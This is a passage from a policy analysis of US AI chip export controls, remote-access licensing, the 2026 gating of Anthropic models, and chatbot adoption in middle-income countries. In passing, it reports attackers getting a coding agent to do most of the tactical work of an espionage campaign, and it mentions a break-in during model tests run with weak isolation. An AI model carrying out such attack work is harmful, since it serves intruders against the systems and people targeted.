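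The rule is inconsistent about what the host government had to do. In one place, the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before granting national status. Under one of the guidelines, however, a company is eligible only if the two governments have an arrangement, and the bureau can revoke the status if either government withdraws. On the stricter reading, a company in Lagos could have met every technical requirement and still been ineligible because Nigeria and the United States had no such arrangement.

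National status was the part of the rule closest to the bargain that supporters of conditional access have in mind. By 2027 one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined, which would have given it a strong reason to accept conditions. The bureau could have made model testing one of those conditions.

### What the 19 guidelines required

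Many of the guidelines are about China. An applicant could have no ties to the military or intelligence services of certain countries, and had to disclose joint ventures with Chinese companies and most Chinese investments in its business. It also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from China and other arms-embargoed countries. This last condition could be expensive, because an operator that had built its network with Huawei equipment might have had to replace much of that equipment before the bureau would clear the operator for Nvidia chips.

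Other rules required companies to track their hardware. Twice a year, companies had to report how many controlled chips they had, where the chips were, and any they had lost, damaged or resold. They could not transfer chips to barred parties without permission, and had to dispose of old ones in a way an inspector could verify.

The physical security rules required server rooms without windows and, at each site, either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year. They also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

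The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the best open-weight model was at least as capable. The guidelines required data centres to keep these weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface for tasks such as running or fine-tuning the model.

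Companies also could not train a model above the 10^26 threshold in a middle-tier country, or rent out computing power for a middle-tier company to do so. They could fine-tune such a model within limits, run it, and let customers send it requests. A start-up in Jakarta could therefore have kept using American models through their developers' servers.

The guidelines required applicants to have a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so, and to ensure that nobody used the chips for abuses such as censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. The second requirement is demanding for a cloud company, which often does not know what its customers are computing. It is also the part of the guidelines closest to AI safety, because it is about what people do with the technology. But a company could meet it while hosting a model that tells anyone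 who asks how to make a weapon.

The bureau's safety argument for the rule was that a gradual spread of AI would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the strongest weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. A delay is useful if somebody uses it to test models and improve safeguards, but the rule did not require buyers or their governments to do either. The guidelines also expressly allowed a validated company to publish model weights.

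### Why nobody had to comply

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet the guidelines on data-centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry, partners and allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster.

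The text then stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to a July 2026 Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the regulations still required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the bureau enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Brazil was not in any of those groups, so the bureau did not enforce the requirement for Brazilian buyers.

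The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats this as a formality, since the May 2025 guidance had already ended enforcement. According to Morrison Foerster, the surviving parts include an exception for companies that make the chips.

The middle-tier caps therefore never bound anyone. No Indonesian buyer lost an order because the country had reached 50,000 H100s, and no Brazilian operator had to vet its staff to get national status. Some companies may have improved their security in early 2025 because they expected the AI Diffusion Rule to apply, but readers cannot tell from its text whether they did. Anyone claiming that the rule raised or lowered safety practice in middle-income countries needs evidence of such preparations, or of governments reacting to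 the announcement.

### Two buyers in the same city

The licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand took effect on 19 November 2026. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it has no national caps, and it depends heavily on who owns the buyer.

Suppose two companies in São Paulo each order 2,000 H100s, one a subsidiary of a US cloud company and the other owned by Brazilian investors. Both need a licence unless an exclusion applies.

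The subsidiary qualifies for a licence exception because its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has to file the required reports. The Brazilian operator has to apply for a licence even if it has better locks and stricter customer checks than its American competitor, though these might help its application.

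Ownership still matters afterwards. The US company would need a licence to sell its used chips to the Brazilian operator. If a US company buys the Brazilian operator, the exclusion should cover the operator's future orders, even if the staff and the building stay the same.

The Brazilian operator could also rent chips from the US company instead of buying them. This provision would not require a licence, because the chips would not change hands. The separate limits on remote access apply to customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Renting from an American provider may now be the quickest legal way for many Brazilian companies to use advanced chips.

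This could have a side effect on safety practice. US cloud companies would supervise more Brazilian customers, but fewer chips would be locally owned, which could make it harder for a Brazilian public body to get its own hardware for testing models. The size of both effects will depend on how quickly the bureau processes licences and how many it refuses.

The three sets of rules since January 2025 would have treated buyers in São Paulo as follows.

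| Buyer and order | AI Diffusion Rule as written | In practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company, 2,000 H100s | No separate licence if it has universal status and follows the guidelines | No licence | No licence, subject to reporting |
| Brazilian-owned operator, 2,000 H100s | Licence, with approval likely until the country reaches its cap, or national status | No licence | Licence |
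| Brazilian university, 64 H100s bought directly from the exporter | No licence, but a certificate | No licence | Licence, unless another exception applies |

The university is probably worse off than it would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, even though many people attacked that rule as too strict. The November 2026 rule removed several of the old licence exceptions, apparently including the one for small orders. The US cloud company is clearly better off, because the new exclusion requires only reports. As a universal validated end user, it would have had to follow detailed guidelines on security and human rights.

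Governments can be penalised too. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Trager, Harack and Reuel also proposed trade penalties, but for countries that regulate AI badly. A Brazilian government that wants to avoid the bureau's penalties should put its effort into customs inspections and company ownership records, since a laboratory for testing models would not help.

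The bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 2027, so some of the details may change.

### How the United Arab Emirates moved up

In July 2026 the US government moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into a more favourable export control group. The UAE is a high-income country, but its case shows middle-income countries what the United States rewards.

The Federal Register notice removed the UAE from two country groups that carried extra restrictions because of concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. It also added the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. Membership does not require high income, since India, a lower-middle-income country, has been in the group since 2018.

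The promotion did not open up the chip trade for everyone in the country. The UAE as a whole still needs licences for advanced chips, and the notice exempts only the following:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they have to apply again to keep the exemption.
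- Eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary considers US national security and foreign policy interests and the company's compliance record. A private company in Abu Dhabi that is not on the list is therefore in much the same position as the Brazilian-owned operator in São Paulo.

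The Federal Register notice gives reasons why the UAE deserved better treatment, though it does not describe a formal exchange. The country had built a system for controlling trade in sensitive goods and worked closely with a US export control officer based there. It was a major defence partner, had recently supported the United States in a military operation, and had invested more than $1 trillion in the US economy. The notice ties the easier access to chips to a technology cooperation deal the two governments made in May 2025. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UAE had also accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

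The reasons in the notice do not include an AI safety law, a public testing body or a system for reporting AI incidents. Brazil or Indonesia could copy the trade controls, which would improve the security of chips and perhaps of model weights. Neither could match the investment, and both would have to think hard about limiting their cooperation with China.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also promotes AI exports. President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support.

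The packages have to be "full-stack", covering everything from hardware to applications. Each one includes AI chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. It also needs systems for preparing data, AI models, measures to protect those models from attack, and applications for fields such as health care or agriculture. The companies have to explain who will build, own and run the data centres.

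Selected packages can receive diplomatic support and federal finance, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. There is also money for feasibility studies. The finance could matter a lot in a country like Nigeria, where the cost of borrowing may be a bigger obstacle than a US export licence. The programme had received 78 applications from sellers by July 2026, but that number is a poor guide to how many governments or companies abroad want the packages.

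The executive order requires the companies to follow US export controls, outbound investment rules and policies on who may use the technology. It also requires security and cybersecurity measures for the models. It does not require anyone to test how the models behave, check their refusals in the buyer's language, or report incidents to the buyer's government.

The programme could still spread safeguards, because a package includes a model. An export licence lets a hospital in Surabaya buy chips and run any model it likes on them. A full-stack package would give the same hospital an American model, and the big American developers generally train their models to refuse some harmful requests. The programme is therefore more relevant than any of the licensing rules to the safeguards people encounter. But the order doesn't stop the hospital from later running an open-weight model on the same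 servers.

### Counting the conditions

The table below groups the conditions in these documents by main purpose. It covers what a buyer outside the top tier, its supplier or its government would have to do for the buyer to get chips.

| Source of the conditions | Anti-diversion | Physical and cyber security | Human rights | Safety of model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, guidelines for validated end users | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
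| AI Diffusion Rule, extra conditions for national status | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, ordinary licences and the doubled cap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| November 2026 rule | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UAE reclassification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| American AI Exports Program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The count includes 16 of the 19 guidelines and leaves out the three on record-keeping, certification and enforcement, which apply to all the others. The ten anti-diversion guidelines cover military ties, Chinese technology, foreign ownership, chip transfers, transfers within a company, geographic limits, frontier training, the location of model weights, chip reports and disposal. The five security guidelines cover the company's general record, the data centre, AI-specific cybersecurity, shipping and staff. The three conditions counted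 for the November 2026 rule are the licence, the reports on sales to US-owned buyers, and the checks that data centres must make on their customers. The two for the UAE are approval by name and the requirement that G42 and Core42 become US companies or apply again.

Some of these choices are debatable. Limits on where companies can train frontier models have as much to do with preserving the US lead as with preventing diversion, and the guideline on storing model weights could go under security. The count also gives a one-line promise the same weight as a huge technical standard. The data-centre guideline alone incorporates hundreds of security controls, so security would have taken up far more of a company's time and money than one would expect from the count.

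The zero in the last column is harder to dispute. The best candidate for that column is the guideline on AI-specific cybersecurity, which required companies to log how customers used models and to follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems securely. Following that advice might involve some model testing, but mainly to see whether an attacker could compromise the models. The AI Diffusion Rule also gave the AI Safety Institute, the US body for testing models, the task of helping to decide which open-weight model was the most powerful, so that the bureau knew which closed models to control.

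The guidelines also included a form of incident reporting. A company had to tell the bureau in Washington within 30 days if somebody stole, lost or tampered with chips in transit. That guideline concerned hardware, and it would not have required the company to tell the Kenyan authorities if a model had helped a customer in Nairobi break into a bank.

The chip export rules give very little support to the argument for conditional access. Apart from reports about hardware, they require none of the safety duties that the argument predicts for buyers. These are the policies the United States has chosen so far, and it could add a testing requirement to chip licences at any time.

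Researchers also cannot tell from legal texts whether anyone complied. The AI Diffusion Rule would have produced some evidence, because it required companies to get annual certificates from outside assessors and open their records to inspection, but the government dropped it before the first certificates were due. By early December, the November 2026 rule had been in force for less than three weeks. Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips with false shipping papers, so a signed certificate is weak evidence of where a chip ends up. To find out whether a data centre in Jakarta checks its customers, researchers would need inspection results, enforcement cases or suppliers' reports to the bureau.

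## Licensing remote access to chips and to advanced models

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could usually rent one in Jakarta or São Paulo. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in January 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position by requiring a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies to data centres in every country, so it affects operators in Nigeria as well as those in Brazil and Indonesia, which also need licences to import chips.

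In 2026 the US government also began to license the use of AI models, although only through an order to one company. Both measures make access depend on who the user is. In principle this could improve safety, because a cloud company that has to know its customers might notice a dangerous one.

### How the remote-access control works

The control applies to chips rather than to rental contracts. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding the question. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

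12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At $25,000 each, the 760 chips needed to reach the threshold would cost about $19 million. Because the threshold is based on total performance, only 380 chips would be needed if they were twice as fast.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned with computing power that can train or run advanced models. A rough calculation shows what 760 H100s can do. If they achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed during training, a reasonable assumption, the total is:

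760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

At that rate it would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that stays just under the threshold would therefore struggle to train a frontier model at that site, but it could fine-tune models, run experiments or serve customers. It could run 11 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips per copy.

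The rule limits Chinese companies as customers but does not stop anyone from running Chinese models. A Brazilian cloud company can host Kimi K3 for Brazilian hospitals on as many H100s as it owns, as long as it does not supply the computing power to or for Moonshot.

Operators might try to avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, so the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that do none of this apparently count separately. A customer could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, although each operator would have to check that it was not helping to evade the rule.

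A product made abroad can normally fall outside US export law if US parts make up a small enough share of its value. The rule also disallows this exemption, so a server company in Malaysia cannot avoid the licence by building controlled chips into its own machines.

### An operator near Jakarta

The operator and customers below are invented. The operator bought its 3,000 H100s in 2025, when the bureau was not enforcing a licence requirement for Indonesia. The table counts only the chips that matter for the threshold.

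| Date | Event | H100s counted | TPP | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | A Chinese AI laboratory is renting 500 H100s when the rule takes effect | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| December 2026 | A Chinese online retailer rents 400 to recommend products to shoppers | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| January 2027 | The laboratory rents another 200 | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| March 2027 | A Chinese company buys a Singaporean start-up that already rents 100 | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes |

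The retailer's chips do not count because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. If the retailer trained a chatbot on the same chips, the exemption would presumably no longer apply, and the operator would already be over the threshold in December.

From March the operator needs a licence to keep supplying both customers, even though it has rented out no extra chips. The start-up runs the same software as before, on hardware that has been in Indonesia for over a year. But the control also covers changes of use after delivery, and it applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. Instead of getting a licence, the operator could drop one customer or move some of the work to a site with no links to this one.

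This example counts the two Chinese customers together, which is the cautious reading. The bureau's summary refers to supplying "companies", while its more detailed explanation refers to "an entity". If the threshold applied to each customer separately, the operator would still be below it. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for public comment.

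An operator that was already over the threshold before 19 November must get a licence within 90 days to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. An operator that misses the deadline and keeps its Chinese customers will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will become uncompetitive within a few years.

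The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, 29 days before that deadline. Operators will probably have to apply before they know whether the bureau will change the threshold. They may also worry about what an application reveals, since Morrison Foerster say the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of past arrangements with Chinese customers.

### What operators must know about their customers

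The operator near Jakarta has to know where each customer is headquartered, who ultimately owns it, and whether anyone in a listed country controls it indirectly. It also has to know whether a customer is reselling the computing power, because the rule covers indirect access. To use the recommender exemption, it needs at least some idea of what the customer is computing. Ownership can change, so checking only at sign-up is not enough.

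Some of these checks would help with safety. If somebody used rented chips to attack a bank, investigators would want to know who the customer was, and many small cloud companies may have little more than an email address and a card number. An operator also has to check customers who turn out to have no Chinese owners, so its records should cover Indonesian companies too.

But the rule is designed to find Chinese companies, and most dangerous customers will not be Chinese companies that rent 760 H100s. A Brazilian fraud ring with Brazilian owners would pass the ownership check and would need far less computing power. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that using a leading model for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65.

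The recommender exemption comes closest to a safety check, because it depends on what customers do with the chips. An operator that can distinguish product recommendations from language-model training has information useful to a safety regulator, but it still does not know whether a language model refuses harmful requests.

The Indonesian or Brazilian government could build on these checks at fairly low cost. It would still have to pass a law to create a register of large computing customers or a duty to report serious misuse, but operators would already have much of the necessary information because of the US rule.

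### Customer checks for chip sales to China

The rule of January 2026 on selling H200-class chips to China has more detailed know-your-customer terms than the November rule's general call for "robust due diligence". It offers case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies evidence about the buyer and the people who will use the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires:

- A description of the buyer's procedures for keeping out prohibited users and uses, including military use and work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
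- A list of intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have a parent company there.
- A description of physical security at the buyer's site.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, verification that neither it nor its customers will pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission, or give prohibited users remote access to the resulting algorithms.

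The ban on weapons work overlaps with AI safety more than an ownership check does, because safety researchers have long wanted cloud companies to actually look for customers developing biological weapons. The paperwork gives little assurance that the companies will do so. The exporter forwards the buyer's description of its own procedures, and the bureau's standard estimate of 29.7 minutes to complete a licence application apparently excludes time for any investigation.

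The term on model weights could reduce the supply of open-weight models that users in middle-income countries such as Brazil and Nigeria can download. Publishing an open-weight model passes its weights to everyone, so a Chinese laboratory that trained one on rented H200s might need the bureau's permission to publish it. It is unclear whether the bureau reads the term this way. The term does not seem to cover a laboratory that buys the chips and keeps them for its own use.

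These conditions apply to exports to China and Macau. Buyers in Brazil do not have to meet them, although the bureau could ask for similar evidence when it reviews licences for exports there.

### Early effects on data centres

Sellers seem to have gone further than the November rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks paused loans. Data-centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

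According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure covers less than three weeks, and some of this business will probably come back once companies get licences or find other tenants.

The effect on local users is hard to predict. An Indonesian university might find it easier to rent time on chips that a Chinese tenant has given up. It might also lose a planned data centre that made financial sense only with a large Chinese customer.

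SemiAnalysis also argues that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been diverted to China, much more than the known smuggling cases suggest. That is roughly a million H100s, if each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went first.

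The trade category includes ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the researchers take this as a sign that they contain AI chips. This is decent evidence of large flows, but it cannot show how many of the chips were restricted. It also makes the bureau's concern about Indonesia and Malaysia easier to understand. The researchers do not discuss Brazil in this part of their argument.

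Nanos and colleagues say that under the new control, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Some customers who leave data centres in Jakarta may therefore move to the United States.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Access to closed models developed in a less orderly way. The Commerce Department's June 2026 licensing order on Anthropic's two most advanced models covered every foreign person, including those living in the United States. The likely reason was the models' ability to find security flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

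Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The title of a June 2026 alert by the law firm Mayer Brown, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, states that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, so the order allowed some exceptions.

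Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the return of both models to 1 July, an interruption of 19 days. The dates do not show whether the interruption improved safeguards. Users in Lagos, like everyone else, gained some protection if Anthropic had to strengthen the models' refusals or its monitoring to get them back. If the government merely lifted the restriction, they lost 19 days of access without any improvement in safety practice.

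The order also departed from the bureau's earlier approach. According to Wiley Rein, the bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, as long as they could not download it or receive controlled technology. A subscription to a closed model seems to fit that description, so a company in Nairobi that had read the bureau's opinions would have had little reason to expect that its access needed a licence.

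The chip rule gave data-centre operators a numerical threshold, 90 days to apply and a chance to object, but users of the two models got none of these. The November rule did not give them a standing set of criteria either, because it removed the category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

### Limited releases

Since June, the US government has also influenced who gets new models first. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice, partly because OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

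These restrictions have been temporary so far. Anthropic's models became available again, and the limits on GPT-5.6 applied to its initial release. A Kenyan or Brazilian company can therefore expect to get most American frontier models eventually, though perhaps later than the first American customers. It can also lose access at short notice. The company has no good way to plan for these delays and losses because, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November, the administration would not disclose details of the framework.

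Secrecy is a problem for safety practice as well as for business. If the US government tests a model during those 30 days and finds that its safeguards fail in Portuguese, a regulator in Brasília would want to know before the model reaches Brazilian schools. If the administration keeps the results secret, Brazil gets the model late and without the information that might have justified the delay. A Brazilian testing body that wanted early access would have to negotiate with the developer or the US government.

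### Whether gating helps safety

There is a reasonable case for restricting the strongest models for a while. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 included tests on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs website code in Chrome. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Somebody who lost access to the best closed models in July could not have regained this ability by downloading Kimi K3.

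The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary users would have got less help. But safeguards do not always work, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Keeping a more capable model away from such attackers for a few weeks could give software companies time to fix the flaws it had found. Banks in Lagos and Jakarta use the same operating systems and browsers as American banks, so they would benefit from those fixes even if they never had access to the model.

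However, nationality is a poor way to decide who should have access. Most foreign users are harmless, and a state-sponsored group could set up an American company or steal an American's account. The order also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, run with reduced safeguards and poor isolation. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how people deploy and contain it.

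Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that the withdrawal gives governments a reason to hedge with models that nobody can switch off. This prediction is plausible, but it rests on one episode. Only two models disappeared, for 19 days, and users could switch to other American models in the meantime. A health ministry in Brazil that lost its best chatbot for that long might well conclude that it needed a second American supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe the danger to national security as prospective, since most successful intrusions still depend on basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

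The case for hedging becomes much stronger if withdrawals are frequent or long, or if they happen during an attack. A ministry that used one of these models to search its own systems for flaws could lose access just as attackers began exploiting those flaws. The foreign ministries and security agencies that decide on national AI programmes are likely to take that risk more seriously than a business would.

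Brief restrictions on a few models with unusual hacking ability seem defensible, but the way the government imposed this one does not. Much of the harm to trust came from cutting off allies without notice or published criteria. However, giving 90 days' notice would leave a dangerous model available during that time. A developer could partly avoid this problem by limiting a model before its general release, so that fewer people come to depend on it and then lose access.

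Better records of who its users were might also have let Anthropic keep the models running for Americans and for any foreign hospitals or utilities that the government had approved. The episode gives other developers a reason to collect this information, which would also help them trace misuse. But the same records would make it much easier to cut off every customer in Brazil or Nigeria without inconveniencing anyone in the United States, which might make the government more willing to do it.

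### Pending legislation

Congress had not settled any of this in law by early December 2026. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues listed two bills, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and MATCH, as still pending. RASA would write remote access into the export control statute. That would give the November rule a firmer basis than the bureau's decision to narrow its own earlier opinions, and one that a later administration would find harder to reverse. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that Congress was also considering tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

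## Which AI models people in middle-income countries use

Restrictions on chips and models can change the safeguards people encounter only if they change which models people use. In 2025, most chatbot users in middle-income countries apparently still used American services. Chinese services, above all DeepSeek, gained ground in all 135 countries that researchers tracked, with the largest gains in developing countries and in countries close to China. There is little evidence that US export controls caused this, although the data are poor at separating causes. The best country-level figures on model use are also old by AI standards, since they stop at the end of 2025, more than six months before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

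### Website visits in 135 countries

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) counted visits to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. Their figures come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a sample of devices around the world.

Monthly visits to AI services rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American services received about 93 percent of them. The Chinese share rose from 3 percent in December 2024 to 13 percent in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. Over the same period, monthly visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million to 763 million. By August, the Chinese share had fallen to about 6 percent, or roughly 500 million visits.

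Traffic to American services kept growing throughout, so the surge looks more like additional use than a mass departure from those services. Some people probably switched, but traffic totals can't be used to count them. The worldwide figures also include visits from China, where Chinese services dominate, so the Chinese services' share in the rest of the world must have been below 6 percent.

Chinese services' share of visits varies widely by country. In the first eight months of 2025, it was above 10 percent in 30 countries and above 20 percent in 11. In Yemen it rose from 5.1 percent in 2024 to 35.3 percent in 2025, and in the United States from 0.4 to 4.4 percent.

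Before R1's release, a country's income did not predict its use of Chinese services. Afterwards, poorer countries tended to use them more, with a correlation of −0.25 between the Chinese share and GDP per person. The correlation held up when Wang and Siler-Evans controlled for political system and earlier use of Chinese services. But it is weak, since squaring it shows that income accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries.

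Wang and Siler-Evans do not discuss shares for Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria individually. They list South America and Africa among the regions with the largest gains, and Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia among those with small gains. Southeast Asia, which includes Indonesia, is on neither list.

### What website visits miss

Counts of website visits leave out mobile app use, which could be a serious problem in countries where most people go online by phone. Wang and Siler-Evans checked their results against app data from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. By June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as the ChatGPT and Gemini apps combined, which roughly matches the web figures.

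They also leave out software that sends requests directly to a model. If a Lagos bank builds its customer service on a Chinese model, its customers use that model without visiting a Chinese website. This kind of access brought in about 28 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2024 and about 85 percent of Anthropic's.

Finally, they miss models that people download and run themselves. Wang and Siler-Evans think this makes their estimate of the Chinese share too low, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many leading models and most of the leading American models are closed.

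The lack of data on downloaded models matters most for safety practice, because DeepSeek can log requests and block harmful ones on its website but not on downloaded copies. The website data show people adding a Chinese supplier to an American one, but do not measure how many have moved to models that nobody monitors.

### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adjusts these data for access to devices and for mobile use, and applies the method to 147 economies. The figures below for some of the relevant countries are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

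| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 18.3% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% |

Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. Nigeria's figure is the same as that of eleven other West African countries in all three periods, so it is probably a regional estimate, and comparing Nigeria with Ghana would be meaningless.

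AI use among working-age people reached 18.8 percent worldwide and 16.2 percent in the Global South in the second quarter of 2026, the period covered by the newest edition of Microsoft's report, according to the Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (IT之家, 2026). The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported that Thailand's rate rose to 13.4 percent.

Microsoft's data on which models people use comes from an earlier edition of its report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). It puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, but shows most other countries only in broad bands on a map. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions.

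News organisations reported more exact African figures from the same research, but the figures differ, and it is unclear why. The Associated Press story *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, carried by AM 590 The Answer, gives 11 to 14 percent for countries including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. The Financial Times article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) gives 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Zimbabwe. Of the four countries, only Zimbabwe is middle-income in the World Bank's July 2025 classification.

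Even the higher figures describe few people. Microsoft estimates that 7.6 percent of working-age Zimbabweans used AI in late 2025. If 17 percent of them used DeepSeek, that is:

7.6% × 17% ≈ 1.3% of working-age people

Microsoft also has a stake in the subject. It sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek, and its president, Brad Smith, told Criddle that private capital alone could not compete in Africa with subsidised Chinese companies. Smith wants development banks to help pay for data centres and electricity there, and a large DeepSeek share strengthens his case. Microsoft has published its method and its data on overall AI use, so deliberate distortion is less of a worry than gaps in the data. The company presumably has much better data on Windows computers than on Huawei phones, which are one of the main explanations for DeepSeek's success in Africa.

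Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the broad pattern is more reliable because web traffic and Microsoft's data both show higher DeepSeek use in Africa and Russia than in Europe.

### Downloads and developer use

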